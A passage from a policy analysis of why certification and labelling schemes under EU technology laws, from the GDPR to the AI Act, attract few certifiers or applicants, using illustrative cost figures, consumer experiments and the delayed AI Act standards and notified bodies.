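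Designating more certifiers does not necessarily solve the shortage. A new notified body that recruits its auditors from an existing one does not increase the total number of audits.

### Research on regulating through intermediaries

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a rule-maker and a target. The general model in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary, which can provide expertise, monitor the target and build trust. In Tarn's case the archive regulator is the rule-maker, Tarn is the target and the certifier is the intermediary. *Enriching the RIT framework*, which concludes the same collection of studies, stresses that intermediaries have their own goals, so it matters who selects them and how. The entry condition is a simple example of this, because a certifier that expects a loss will not take part, however useful the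 scheme would be to the public.

A related idea is the *tripartite standards regime*, a term from *Standards, techno-economic networks, and playing fields* for a system in which separate organisations write the standards, accredit the certifiers and certify the firms. Medzini combined the two ideas to study how certificates and codes of conduct entered the GDPR, using 466 documents obtained through freedom of information requests or leaked by activists. Medzini argues that each layer adds expertise, but also complexity and another organisation that may fail to hold firms to account.

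Under the GDPR, regulators can control certification when they accredit a certifier, when the certifier awards or renews a certificate, and when they investigate a possible breach. Medzini warns that using their full powers at all three points could deter certifiers and applicants, and advises regulators to supervise more from a distance.

This warning cannot explain the GDPR's early delay, which came before any certifier had been through those controls. Medzini's argument may still explain why certifiers hesitate now. A survey of companies that considered accreditation but decided against it would help test this.

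Separating the criteria, accreditation and certification does not by itself stop schemes. This three-part structure has spread around the world since the 1990s, according to *Under the Influence of Commercial Values* (2022), a study of the Swedish certification market. The permanent American programme for health records used it, and certifiers kept approving products.

Codes of conduct are a closer comparison. A trade association writes the code, and a private body accredited by the data protection regulator monitors the firms that sign up. This takes fewer steps than certification, because the general standard for certifiers does not apply and the national accreditation body has no role. By September 2021 the European Data Protection Board had registered three codes and no certification schemes, which fits the view that extra steps cause delay. But codes also had a head start, because the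 EU's 1995 data protection directive already provided for them.

Under that directive, no accredited private body stood between the regulator and the firm. Even so, European regulators ruled on only three Europe-wide codes. They approved one for direct marketing, treated one for airlines as a suggested framework, and rejected one on doping in sport. In 2003 the Commission said publicly that it was disappointed that so few organisations had applied. Voluntary data protection tools were therefore little used even before the GDPR introduced its chain of intermediaries. The theory accounts well for the number of parties that have to act and the reasons one might not, but much less well for firms' lack of interest.

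### Remedies and what they cost

The American health records programme used temporary accreditation, which let certifiers start work under simple rules while officials prepared the permanent ones. In the archive example, if provisional approval cost €30,000, a certifier would need only five certificates to cover it and could pay for full accreditation once it had customers. However, the first certificates would rest on less thorough checks. Before Tarn pays for a certificate, the authority should decide whether it would remain valid if the provisional certifier later failed accreditation. A fixed end date also helps, although the American programme ran past its own.

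The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 would allow 12 months to develop a scheme after the Commission requests it. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) calls this limit binding, while the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* says that it applies "by default", which suggests exceptions. Adopting the scheme would take additional time after the 12 months.

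A deadline for an authority works best when missing it has a consequence. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to "strive" has none, and the medical device deadlines fell on manufacturers, who could not speed up the designation of certifiers. A law could provide that the last published draft applies temporarily if the authority has not adopted a final text in time. That would put pressure on the authority, but it could bring poor criteria into force. It would also favour governments that liked the draft, so the others would contest it earlier.

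**A public body as first certifier.** A public agency can start certifying without making a profit, as the agencies behind the Singaporean and German device labels did. But if the agency charged archives €27,000 for an audit and private certifiers had to match that, their margin per audit would halve to €3,000 and they would need 41 certificates instead of 21. The agency might then remain the only certifier.

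Public funding can also be temporary. For planned EU schemes that attest individuals' cybersecurity skills, the European Commission would fully fund ENISA's work for three years and share the cost with fee-payers for the next two. After that, fees would cover all of it. The work would need eight posts, costing about €1 million a year. Even with this funding, the Commission expects the first scheme to take five years to set up, test and roll out.

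A cheaper option is for the government to promise to cover the first archive certifier's loss if it attracts too few customers. With 12 applicants, this would cost the government €49,540, and with 21 it would cost nothing. The promise would give the certifier less reason to look for customers, so the government might cover only part of the loss.

Under Germany's draft law for the Cyber Resilience Act, the national accreditation body would normally assess organisations applying to become notified bodies. If accreditation seemed likely to produce too few, the Federal Office for Information Security could assess applicants itself, according to Euro Security's *TeleTrusT criticises draft CRA implementing legislation*. This would ease a backlog at the accreditation body but not a shortage of auditors.

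McAllister lists the adoption of private standards by public authorities among the strong ways for governments to use private regulation. Adopting an existing standard saves drafting time, and it lowers F because some certifiers already know the standard. Such standards existed when the GDPR was drafted. The European Privacy Seal, EuroPriSe, dates from 2007, and a German regulator ran it from 2009 to 2013. France's regulator issued four labels of its own, one of them for firms' data protection procedures. The law could have recognised these schemes for a few years while they adapted to the new rules. Instead, schemes without the new approval had no guarantee that regulators would take them into account, and EuroPriSe had to go through the same procedure as a new scheme.

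However, an existing standard rarely matches a new law exactly. The Commission planned to specify by the end of 2026 the conditions under which an EUCC certificate gives a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act. Work on the EUCC was already well advanced when the EU wrote the Act, so the scheme's design does not reflect the Act's requirements for handling vulnerabilities. The older scheme saves certified manufacturers less work if they must separately prove that they meet many of those requirements.

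## Why firms do not apply, and which obstacle explains which case

Even with approved rules and willing certifiers, a scheme goes unused if firms would lose money by applying. In the example where Tarn and a certifier waited for each other, the certificate was worth €5,000 more to Tarn than it cost, but for many firms a certificate is worth less than it costs.

### The applicant's decision

A firm gains by applying if

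S + W + R > F + T + E

On the left, S is the profit on extra sales, W is the compliance work that the certificate saves, and R is the reduction in expected fines and claims. On the right, F is the certifier's fees, T is the cost of staff time, and E is the expected cost of exposing faults.

A firm that doubts its own practices may prefer to avoid an audit (obstacle E). The audit would leave a written record of any problems it found, and under the GDPR a certifier must tell the regulator why it granted or withdrew a certificate.

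These figures are invented and cover a three-year certificate. Tarn pays €30,000 in fees and spends €25,000 of staff time on preparation and upkeep. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that the audit exposes a fault costing it €50,000, so E is €5,000. With the certificate, Tarn wins two extra contracts with a profit of €10,000 each and saves €4,000 a year in answering customers' security questionnaires. It also faces a 3 per cent chance of a €200,000 fine, an expected loss of €6,000, and expects the certificate to cut that loss by a quarter.

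| | Optional certificate | Purchasing rule | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: profit on sales won or kept | €20,000 | €72,000 | €20,000 |
| W: compliance work saved | €12,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| R: legal risk reduced | €1,500 | €1,500 | €6,000 |
| F + T + E: total cost | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| **Result of applying** | **−€26,500** | **+€25,500** | **−€22,000** |

Under the purchasing rule, councils may buy only certified archives. Twelve of Tarn's contracts, each with a profit of €6,000, come up for renewal during the three years, and Tarn would lose them all without a certificate. It wins no extra contracts, because its competitors get certified too. The rule changes certification from a clear loss to a clear gain for Tarn, although councils would probably pay some of the €60,000 through higher prices.

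The safe harbour removes Tarn's entire expected fine, but that is only €6,000, so it makes certification worthwhile only for a firm with more to lose. If Tarn stored hospital records and faced a 3 per cent chance of €1.5 million in claims, its expected loss would be €45,000. An optional certificate that cut this by a quarter would still leave Tarn €16,750 worse off, whereas a safe harbour would leave it €17,000 better off. Patients would then bear the losses from leaks that Tarn no longer had to pay for, so legislators would need considerable confidence in the audit.

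### What buyers would pay for a label

The best evidence on S comes from experiments with shoppers. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 2,918 British adults to choose between imaginary cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearable devices. The products differed in price and functions, and only some carried a security label. Each participant saw one of seven label designs.

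A seal of approval roughly tripled the odds that a participant chose a product. A label promising long support and no sharing of personal data raised the odds about fivefold, and premium functions raised them almost twelvefold. Participants would pay £48 more for a camera with premium functions. To them, most labels were worth between 27 and 63 per cent as much as premium functions.

A label disclosing a short support period and data sharing with third parties still doubled the odds of a purchase, and so did a grade of D on a scale from A to G. Some participants apparently cared more about whether a product had a label than about the label's content, so labels may not reward good products.

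People often overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to reduce this bias by telling 180 Americans that their answers would determine a discount coupon for a real device. Fifty of them compared complete labels for a $60 smart speaker. They would pay $33.63 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for one with no information, more than half the price. They were already interested in buying a smart speaker and had correctly answered questions about the label's terms, so ordinary shoppers would probably pay less.

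In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 participants could earn more by using an AI shopping assistant that might leak their data, and a leak would cost them money. They then bid for a label that removed this risk in a second round. The average bid was close to 15 coins (30 cents), which the researchers had calculated was the most the label could be worth in money. But participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so careless bids would also average about 15.

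Participants who had used the assistant bid 17.7 coins and those who had avoided it bid 13.6, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Participants who learned that their own data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins. Buyers may therefore value a label most after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to affect that purchase.

A manufacturer also has less reason to get an independent audit if buyers won't pay more for it than for the manufacturer's own declaration. Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb, in *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, showed 179 Americans a boxed smart speaker, with or without a label, and described the rules for awarding it. The label reduced concern about security and privacy, but whether an outsider had audited the product made no significant difference. Each version of the survey had only about 26 participants, so the researchers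 could easily have missed a moderate effect. If shoppers don't distinguish audited products from self-declared ones, a maker that pays for a laboratory test gets the same sales as one that fills in a form. That would help explain why Finland's label, which requires an outside assessment, attracted so few products.

Demand also depends on the product. According to *Security Update Labels* (2019), buyers care about security when choosing a home camera but much less when choosing a smart toothbrush.

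Manufacturers in Germany and Finland have not rushed to apply, although the experiments suggest that shoppers would pay this much. The experiments put a label in front of participants and explained it, which shops rarely do. *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, a paper in Communications of the ACM that shares some authors with the $60 speaker study, reports a test of label designs with 518 people. Few participants scanned the QR codes, and a short explanation of what the codes were for hardly helped. The German label and the planned American one both depend on QR codes for detailed information. A label also becomes familiar only once many products carry it, so the first manufacturers to apply pay for recognition that later ones benefit from.

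### Certificates that customers already ask for

Business customers tend to send suppliers a questionnaire or a list of required documents rather than rely on a label on the box. The certificate they ask for is usually a private one. The best known is for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. American customers often ask instead for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls.

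Companies worldwide held 33,290 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR (ISO, 2017), and nearly three times as many, 96,709, in 2024 (GlobalSTD, *ISO Survey 2024*, 2025). GlobalSTD also shows the number doubling between 2023 and 2024, but that jump is an artefact, because the 2023 survey lacked the Chinese certificates (Kline, *ISO 9001 Certification Number*).

Tens of thousands of firms pay for audits that no data protection law requires, so a general dislike of audits cannot explain the empty registers. These firms have customers who ask for a particular certificate. If Tarn already holds ISO/IEC 27001, its customers may see little need for a second certificate, which reduces S. The second certificate would also cost Tarn less, because it could reuse some of the evidence, but it would still have to pay another certifier.

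Lachaud (2020), in *ISO/IEC 27701*, saw a more direct threat in the 2019 standard of that name, which adds privacy to information security management. Certifiers can offer it without waiting for a data protection regulator's approval, and it gives firms a ready-made way to handle both. Lachaud thought it could dominate the market and leave two competing approaches to compliance, though it might also raise the general level of data protection. Neither ISO certificate counts as a GDPR certificate, which may not matter to a customer who wants reassurance but should matter to a firm that wants a regulator to consider its certificate when setting a fine.

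The substitutes also have wider reach. Kamara and colleagues found that firms seemed to favour European and international standards over national ones, and most GDPR schemes are national. European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) slides on their study list three ways to reconcile the two kinds of certificate. Regulators could build GDPR schemes on ISO standards, limit them to subjects that ISO had not covered, such as genetic data and children, or try to get the GDPR's requirements written into the standards. Building on ISO standards would suit Tarn best, because one audit could then serve both its customers and the regulator.

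### The privacy seal on untrustworthy websites

Under the formula, a firm with a poor reputation may also gain more from applying than a trusted one, because a certificate may win it more sales and it risks little if the audit is lax. The applicants are then worse than average, which economists call *adverse selection*.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal for websites. Edelman checked which of about half a million of the most visited sites held the seal, and judged the sites' behaviour using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

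| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A certificate helps buyers identify trustworthy sites only if those sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites had the seal (0.17 per cent), compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38 per cent). A well-informed shopper should therefore have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. The gap remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and in a comparison of only those sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more tests.

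Edelman blamed lax checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, earned a fee for each site it certified, and had withdrawn two certificates in ten years. Its early members were also more trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. This comparison is rough because it relies on past members' later behaviour.

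TRUSTe had already replied to a 2006 draft by Edelman, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change its policies or practices first (TRUSTe, 2006). It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, that two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name were no longer members, and that a third, FunWebProducts, had appeared on its list by mistake. Edelman (2006) answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two former members had kept their seals for at least 8 and 13 months, and that TRUSTe's list had also included six near-identical sites from FunWebProducts' owner.

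Some of TRUSTe's objections are fair. Its seal covered a site's privacy practices, so a site could send large numbers of emails without breaking the rules, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The listing errors matter less, because even if all seven sites were among the 50, removing them would leave 43 untrustworthy sites out of 917, or 4.7 per cent, still nearly twice the rate for sites without the seal. TRUSTe's failure rate and required changes do not refute the finding either, because a site can improve to pass and still be worse than average.

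BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor of TRUSTe, evaluated applicants in detail. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, though the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Price probably did not keep applicants away, since the two seals charged similar maximum fees, just under $8,000 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine.

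GDPR schemes have safeguards that TRUSTe lacked, including accredited certifiers and criteria approved by a regulator. But applicants still choose and pay the certifier. Government backing doesn't guarantee reliable certification either. Chiang and colleagues recount that American government investigators obtained the official Energy Star label for several fake products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock.

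### Is an unused scheme harmful?

Edelman's result gives some support to the view that it doesn't matter if nobody applies. Firms have the same legal duties with or without a certificate, as Article 42(4) of the GDPR states. They can follow published criteria without paying an auditor, and an empty register misleads nobody, whereas TRUSTe's seal may have led shoppers to sites that infected their computers. On this view, legislators who try to fill a register by making certificates cheap and easy to get may do more harm than if they left it empty.

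When a scheme goes unused, a town clerk still cannot tell a careful archive from a careless one, and the regulator still has to inspect everyone with the same small staff. Small firms lose the most, because newcomers cannot rely on a well-known name as proof of quality.

Makers of bad products also benefit from leaving them unlabelled. In the $60 speaker study, participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no information than for one whose label disclosed poor practices. They assumed that an unlabelled speaker was about as safe as the others on the market. In *Communications of the ACM*, the label researchers conclude that a voluntary scheme lets careless manufacturers avoid this lower price by not applying, and they recommend moving towards compulsory labels. Low uptake makes the problem worse, because buyers don't suspect a product for lacking a label when hardly any product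 has one.

An empty register does more harm when buyers have no substitute for the certificate. European cloud customers can rely on national schemes and private certificates, so the lack of an EU scheme leads more to duplicated audits than to weaker security. There is no such substitute when another law already depends on the certificate, as with the EU's digital identity wallets. A weak certificate that buyers trust is worse than none, but a sound scheme that nobody uses still harms the buyers and small firms it was supposed to help.

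### Six regimes, five obstacles

In the table, "yes" means that the obstacle was present. Some entries are judgements, especially those on buyer demand.

| Regime | Scheme late | Certifiers missing | Little legal benefit | Little buyer demand | Political dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR certificates | Yes | Unclear | Yes, except for data transfers | Probably | Over who controls certification, settled in 2016 | Ten schemes, apparently few certificates |
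| EU cybersecurity | Yes | Not for the EUCC | Yes, so far | No | Yes, over cloud and 5G | One of five schemes adopted, and in use |
| Smart-device labels | United States only | United States only | Yes, except for routers in Singapore | Probably, in Germany and Finland | Security inquiry in the United States | From none in the United States to several hundred in Singapore |
| Data-sharing labels | Only the altruism rulebook | Authorities late in many countries | Yes | Probably | No | 33 registered intermediaries, with an unknown number of labels |
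| Medical devices | No | Yes | No | No | No | In use, with long queues |
| US health records | No | No | No | No | No | Nearly all hospitals use certified software |

Neither delay nor a shortage of certifiers distinguishes the unused schemes from the used ones. The EUCC took almost five years to open but attracted certifiers and applicants immediately, while the data-sharing labels were available within months and hardly anyone applied for them. Despite a shortage of certifiers, manufacturers of medical devices queued for years because they could not sell without a certificate.

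In the schemes that are used, firms lose something valuable by staying out. A device maker loses the EU market, and a supplier of health records would have lost hospitals that were counting on federal payments. For the EUCC, the pressure came from customers who already expected Common Criteria certificates. The law can therefore create the incentive or build on one that buyers already provide, and a scheme with neither has few applicants. Singapore is a partial exception, since some firms have labelled products other than routers without any legal need. Its lowest level requires only a declaration, which keeps F and T small.

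The two supply-side obstacles and political disputes explain why some schemes, such as the EU's cloud scheme and the American device label, have not opened. Delay was the main obstacle for GDPR certificates before 2022, but the weak legal benefit and competition from ISO certificates have probably mattered more since then. Weak benefits also best explain the low uptake of the data-sharing labels and the German and Finnish device labels.

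### How far six cases can show causes

Five obstacles, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and six regimes can cover at most six of them. None of the six has few applicants despite a strong legal benefit and a scheme ready to use, which would show that benefits are not enough to attract firms. The regimes also aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each obstacle is among technology laws.

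The two most widely used regimes are both in health care, where governments pay for much of what hospitals buy and already regulate products closely. Certification seems able to work in other sectors too, since the purchasing rule for Britain's Cyber Essentials has brought in many kinds of supplier.

Explaining low uptake by "little buyer demand" also risks circular reasoning, because low uptake is part of the evidence for that lack of demand. The 2019 survey for the European Commission partly avoids this, because firms gave cost and lack of customer interest as reasons before any GDPR scheme existed.

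Changes within a single regime are stronger evidence than comparisons between regimes. Certification of American health records software increased greatly once the HITECH payments began. The country and the kind of software stayed the same, so the payments are the obvious explanation. But the payments also brought many new hospitals and doctors into the market, and vendors would have released some of the new products for them even without a certification requirement.

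## The EU AI Act: standards and certifiers that were not ready

Like the medical device rules, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends on harmonised standards and notified bodies. The Act's main safety duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but neither the standards nor the notified bodies were ready in time. Six days before that date, a new regulation postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

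The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and apply only if the system is *high-risk*. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas in which AI can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself a regulated product, such as software that helps diagnose a disease. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market.

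### Who may assess the system

Article 43 determines whether the provider may do the conformity assessment alone. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
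| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| System in one of the other seven areas of Annex III | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Suppose Tarn starts selling councils two AI systems. One ranks job applicants, and Tarn can do the assessment itself even if no standard exists. The other matches the faces of people entering the town hall against a list of banned visitors. Tarn can assess that one itself only if it has followed standards that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise a notified body must assess it, or the national market surveillance authority if the customer is the police.

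For AI in regulated products, the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of the procedure in the product's own law. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards, as toy makers often can. Under the amended Article 43, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makers keep this option for a product with high-risk AI only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If an AI standard is missing, a toy maker may therefore also have to use a notified body.

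### A missing standard creates customers for missing certifiers

Late standards increase the demand for notified bodies, because a biometric company with no standard to follow cannot assess its own system. Late standards have the same effect for baby monitors under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Suppose forty companies want to sell biometric systems in the EU, and thirty of them would assess their own systems if they could. Until the standards exist, all forty need a notified body, compared with ten afterwards. This extra demand comes at a bad time, because delays in the standards tend to coincide with delays in designating notified bodies.

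The extra demand may not attract certifiers, because it is temporary. In the earlier example of an archive certificate, a certifier needed 21 customers to recover the cost of entering the market. By that measure, forty biometric companies would be enough and ten would not. But a certificate for a biometric system lasts four years at most, after which the holder could switch to self-assessment. A certifier that expects the standards within a year or two may therefore stay out, even if many companies are waiting now. The customer numbers are invented, and an established testing company that only has to add AI to its existing work would need fewer. Some providers would also pay for an outside assessment even if they could assess themselves, to reassure buyers.

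### The shortcut through cybersecurity certificates

Article 15 sets a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems. Under Article 42(2), a system certified under an EU Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet that requirement, as far as the certificate covers it, if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal.

The EUCC is still the only scheme adopted, and none of the others the Commission has requested is for AI. An EUCC certificate might count for part of what Article 15 requires, but probably not for the part on attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or feeding a system inputs designed to fool it.

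The 2026 amendments added a second shortcut in Article 42(3). A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it was repeated to make it more visible. This shortcut will probably be more useful than the certificates, since most software sold in the EU will have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act anyway. It also depends on standards that are only beginning to appear. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

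Tarn would still need a notified body for its face-matching system under either shortcut, because security is only one of the requirements the standards have to cover.

### One standard cited

In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline by more than a year. The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that every provider of high-risk AI must have, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and handling complaints. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards still to come.

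The Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took almost 41 months from request to citation.

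EN 18286 helps every provider, including Tarn with its recruitment software, but it doesn't give biometric companies the right to self-assess. It covers Article 17, on how the provider organises its work. The right to self-assess depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is one of these, and it was still a draft in July 2026 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026)).

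The Commission could break the deadlock by adopting common specifications, which would let providers self-assess just as harmonised standards do. That would take the work away from the standards organisations just as they are finishing it, and industry would object. But the Commission could limit the specifications to biometric systems, where the missing standards do the most harm.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up EU standard-setting and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the changes will probably come too late for the current AI standards. On 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the organisations write AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission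 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The request is reasonable, because the standards determine in practice what the law requires and companies do much of the drafting. Opening up the process halfway through could still cause some delay.

The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It missed its deadline of 2 February 2026, the second deadline it had missed, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. By June it had released a draft (Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026)). Without this guidance, some companies could not tell whether they needed an assessment.

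### Authorities and certifiers

A certifier cannot become a notified body until its country has an authority to designate it. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Hanane Taidi, who heads the certifiers' trade association TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that without the national structures "Conformity Assessment Bodies cannot be notified, and the system cannot fully function." Several countries still had no enforcement authority in early 2026.

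Probably very few notified bodies, and possibly none, had been designated under the AI Act by early December 2026. Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, expected designation procedures to start only in early 2027. The Commission had planned guidelines on the competences certifiers need and the procedure for designating them (European Commission), which suggests that authorities were unsure what to ask of applicants. The first designations will appear in NANDO, the EU's public list of notified bodies.

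The AI Act faced two of the obstacles found in the comparison of the six regimes, late rules and missing certifiers. Demand is not a problem, because the Act's certificates are compulsory where they apply. The closest precedent is medical devices, where the EU also responded by moving the deadline.

### From a flexible date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would also move the data-sharing labels into another law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cites delays in designating national authorities and certifiers, and a lack of harmonised standards, guidance and compliance tools. The Commission expected companies' costs to rise sharply if the duties began before these were in place.

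The Commission wanted the duties to begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case it never did. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, using the Commission's final dates.

| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III areas, including biometrics | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is available, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
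| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the flexible version, a company might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have judged whether its own preparations were complete. Fixed dates let everyone plan, but the duties begin whether or not the standards and certifiers are ready. The medical device deadlines had the same weakness.

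The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Its recitals, which set out the legislators' reasons, closely repeat the Commission's diagnosis and add that common specifications were also late.

The regulation also confirms an exemption for systems already on the market. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Tarn could therefore sell its face-matching system to a single council in November 2027 without an assessment and then offer it to others until 2030.

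Because of this exemption, certifiers under the AI Act start with only new and redesigned systems, whereas nearly every certified product on the market needed a new certificate under the Medical Device Regulation. But providers tend to update AI software much more often than manufacturers redesign a pacemaker, so many older systems may lose the exemption early. How many do will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant changes".

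### Changes to designation

Regulation 2026/1744 makes it easier for existing certifiers to certify AI systems. A body that already certifies lifts or medical devices can file a single application and go through one assessment covering both the product law and the AI Act. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act. Authorities can reuse the documents from earlier designations. However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for it, so each of those laws may need an amendment first.

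The regulation also lists codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set covers the product law, another the kind of biometric system, and a third the technology, such as software that processes images or systems built on generative AI. A certifier for an app that assesses photographs of moles would presumably need the codes for medical devices and for image processing. The codes should stop bodies from certifying technology they do not understand. But some products could lack a qualified certifier even if the total number of notified bodies looks adequate, as happened with medical devices.

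The most important change for the 2028 deadline temporarily lets certifiers already notified under a product law assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers before they have an AI Act designation. Their existing notification must have included a check of their independence and their competence in AI, and they must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

It is not entirely clear how long these bodies can assess AI while they wait for designation. Under recital 18, they should have this power for 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028, but the article itself only requires them to apply by then. If authorities follow the recital closely, a certifier still waiting for its designation would lose its power six months before the duties begin, when manufacturers need it most. Recitals do not bind on their own, and it makes more sense to read the rule as letting certifiers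 that apply in time continue. Still, manufacturers will want an answer from the Commission well before 2028.

The regulation also makes the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, responsible for assessing AI systems that need an outside assessment and either run on the provider's own general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. AI in regulated products is mostly exempt, so the change will mainly affect biometric systems. The Commission must have notified bodies do the assessments, and the provider pays them directly, so the change does not add any auditors.

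### Team-NB's warning

After the Parliament and the Council agreed on the postponement, Team-NB pointed out that almost two years had passed since the Act was adopted, "largely unused by legislators to enable national designation procedures", and that a one-year extension does not make up for the lost time. The authorities can begin designating certifiers only after the EU and the member states adopt further implementing rules, which Team-NB expected in early 2027 if they moved quickly. That leaves about a year and a half to designate the certifiers and then assess the products. Late standards would add to the work, because certifiers need more complex procedures when they have no standard to test against. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices".

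Its members make money from assessments and would benefit from easier designation, but the likely timeline supports their position. The most recent certifiers to qualify under the Medical Device Regulation took 745 days. If AI designations began on 1 February 2027 and took as long, the first certifiers would qualify in mid-February 2029, more than six months after the duties begin.

That comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI Act designation does not require a joint inspection by experts from the Commission and other countries. The national authority assesses the applicant, and other member states then have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it is not. A year might be realistic for designation. But a certifier that qualified in February 2028 would have six months left before the deadline, and about half of the medical device certifiers take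 13 to 18 months for a full assessment. A manufacturer that expects to need 13 months would have to sign a contract by early July 2027.

New designations will therefore come too late for many medical devices, and meeting the 2028 date depends on the temporary power for existing certifiers. It is unclear how many of the 53 medical device bodies can show that their authority checked their competence in AI, which many authorities had little reason to examine closely at the time. The transition for higher-risk medical devices also ends in December 2027, so these bodies' medical software experts will be busy.

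### Did the delay solve anything?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues that its problems lie in its design. Standards are meant to apply across sectors as different as health care, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once, and the simplified procedure will help only if there are enough of them. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the postponed deadline arrives.

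AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the postponement from the opposite side. The digital-rights organisation wants the Act's safeguards to apply and says the Commission should have worked on standards, guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the law. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, also argues that a delay is not a solution.

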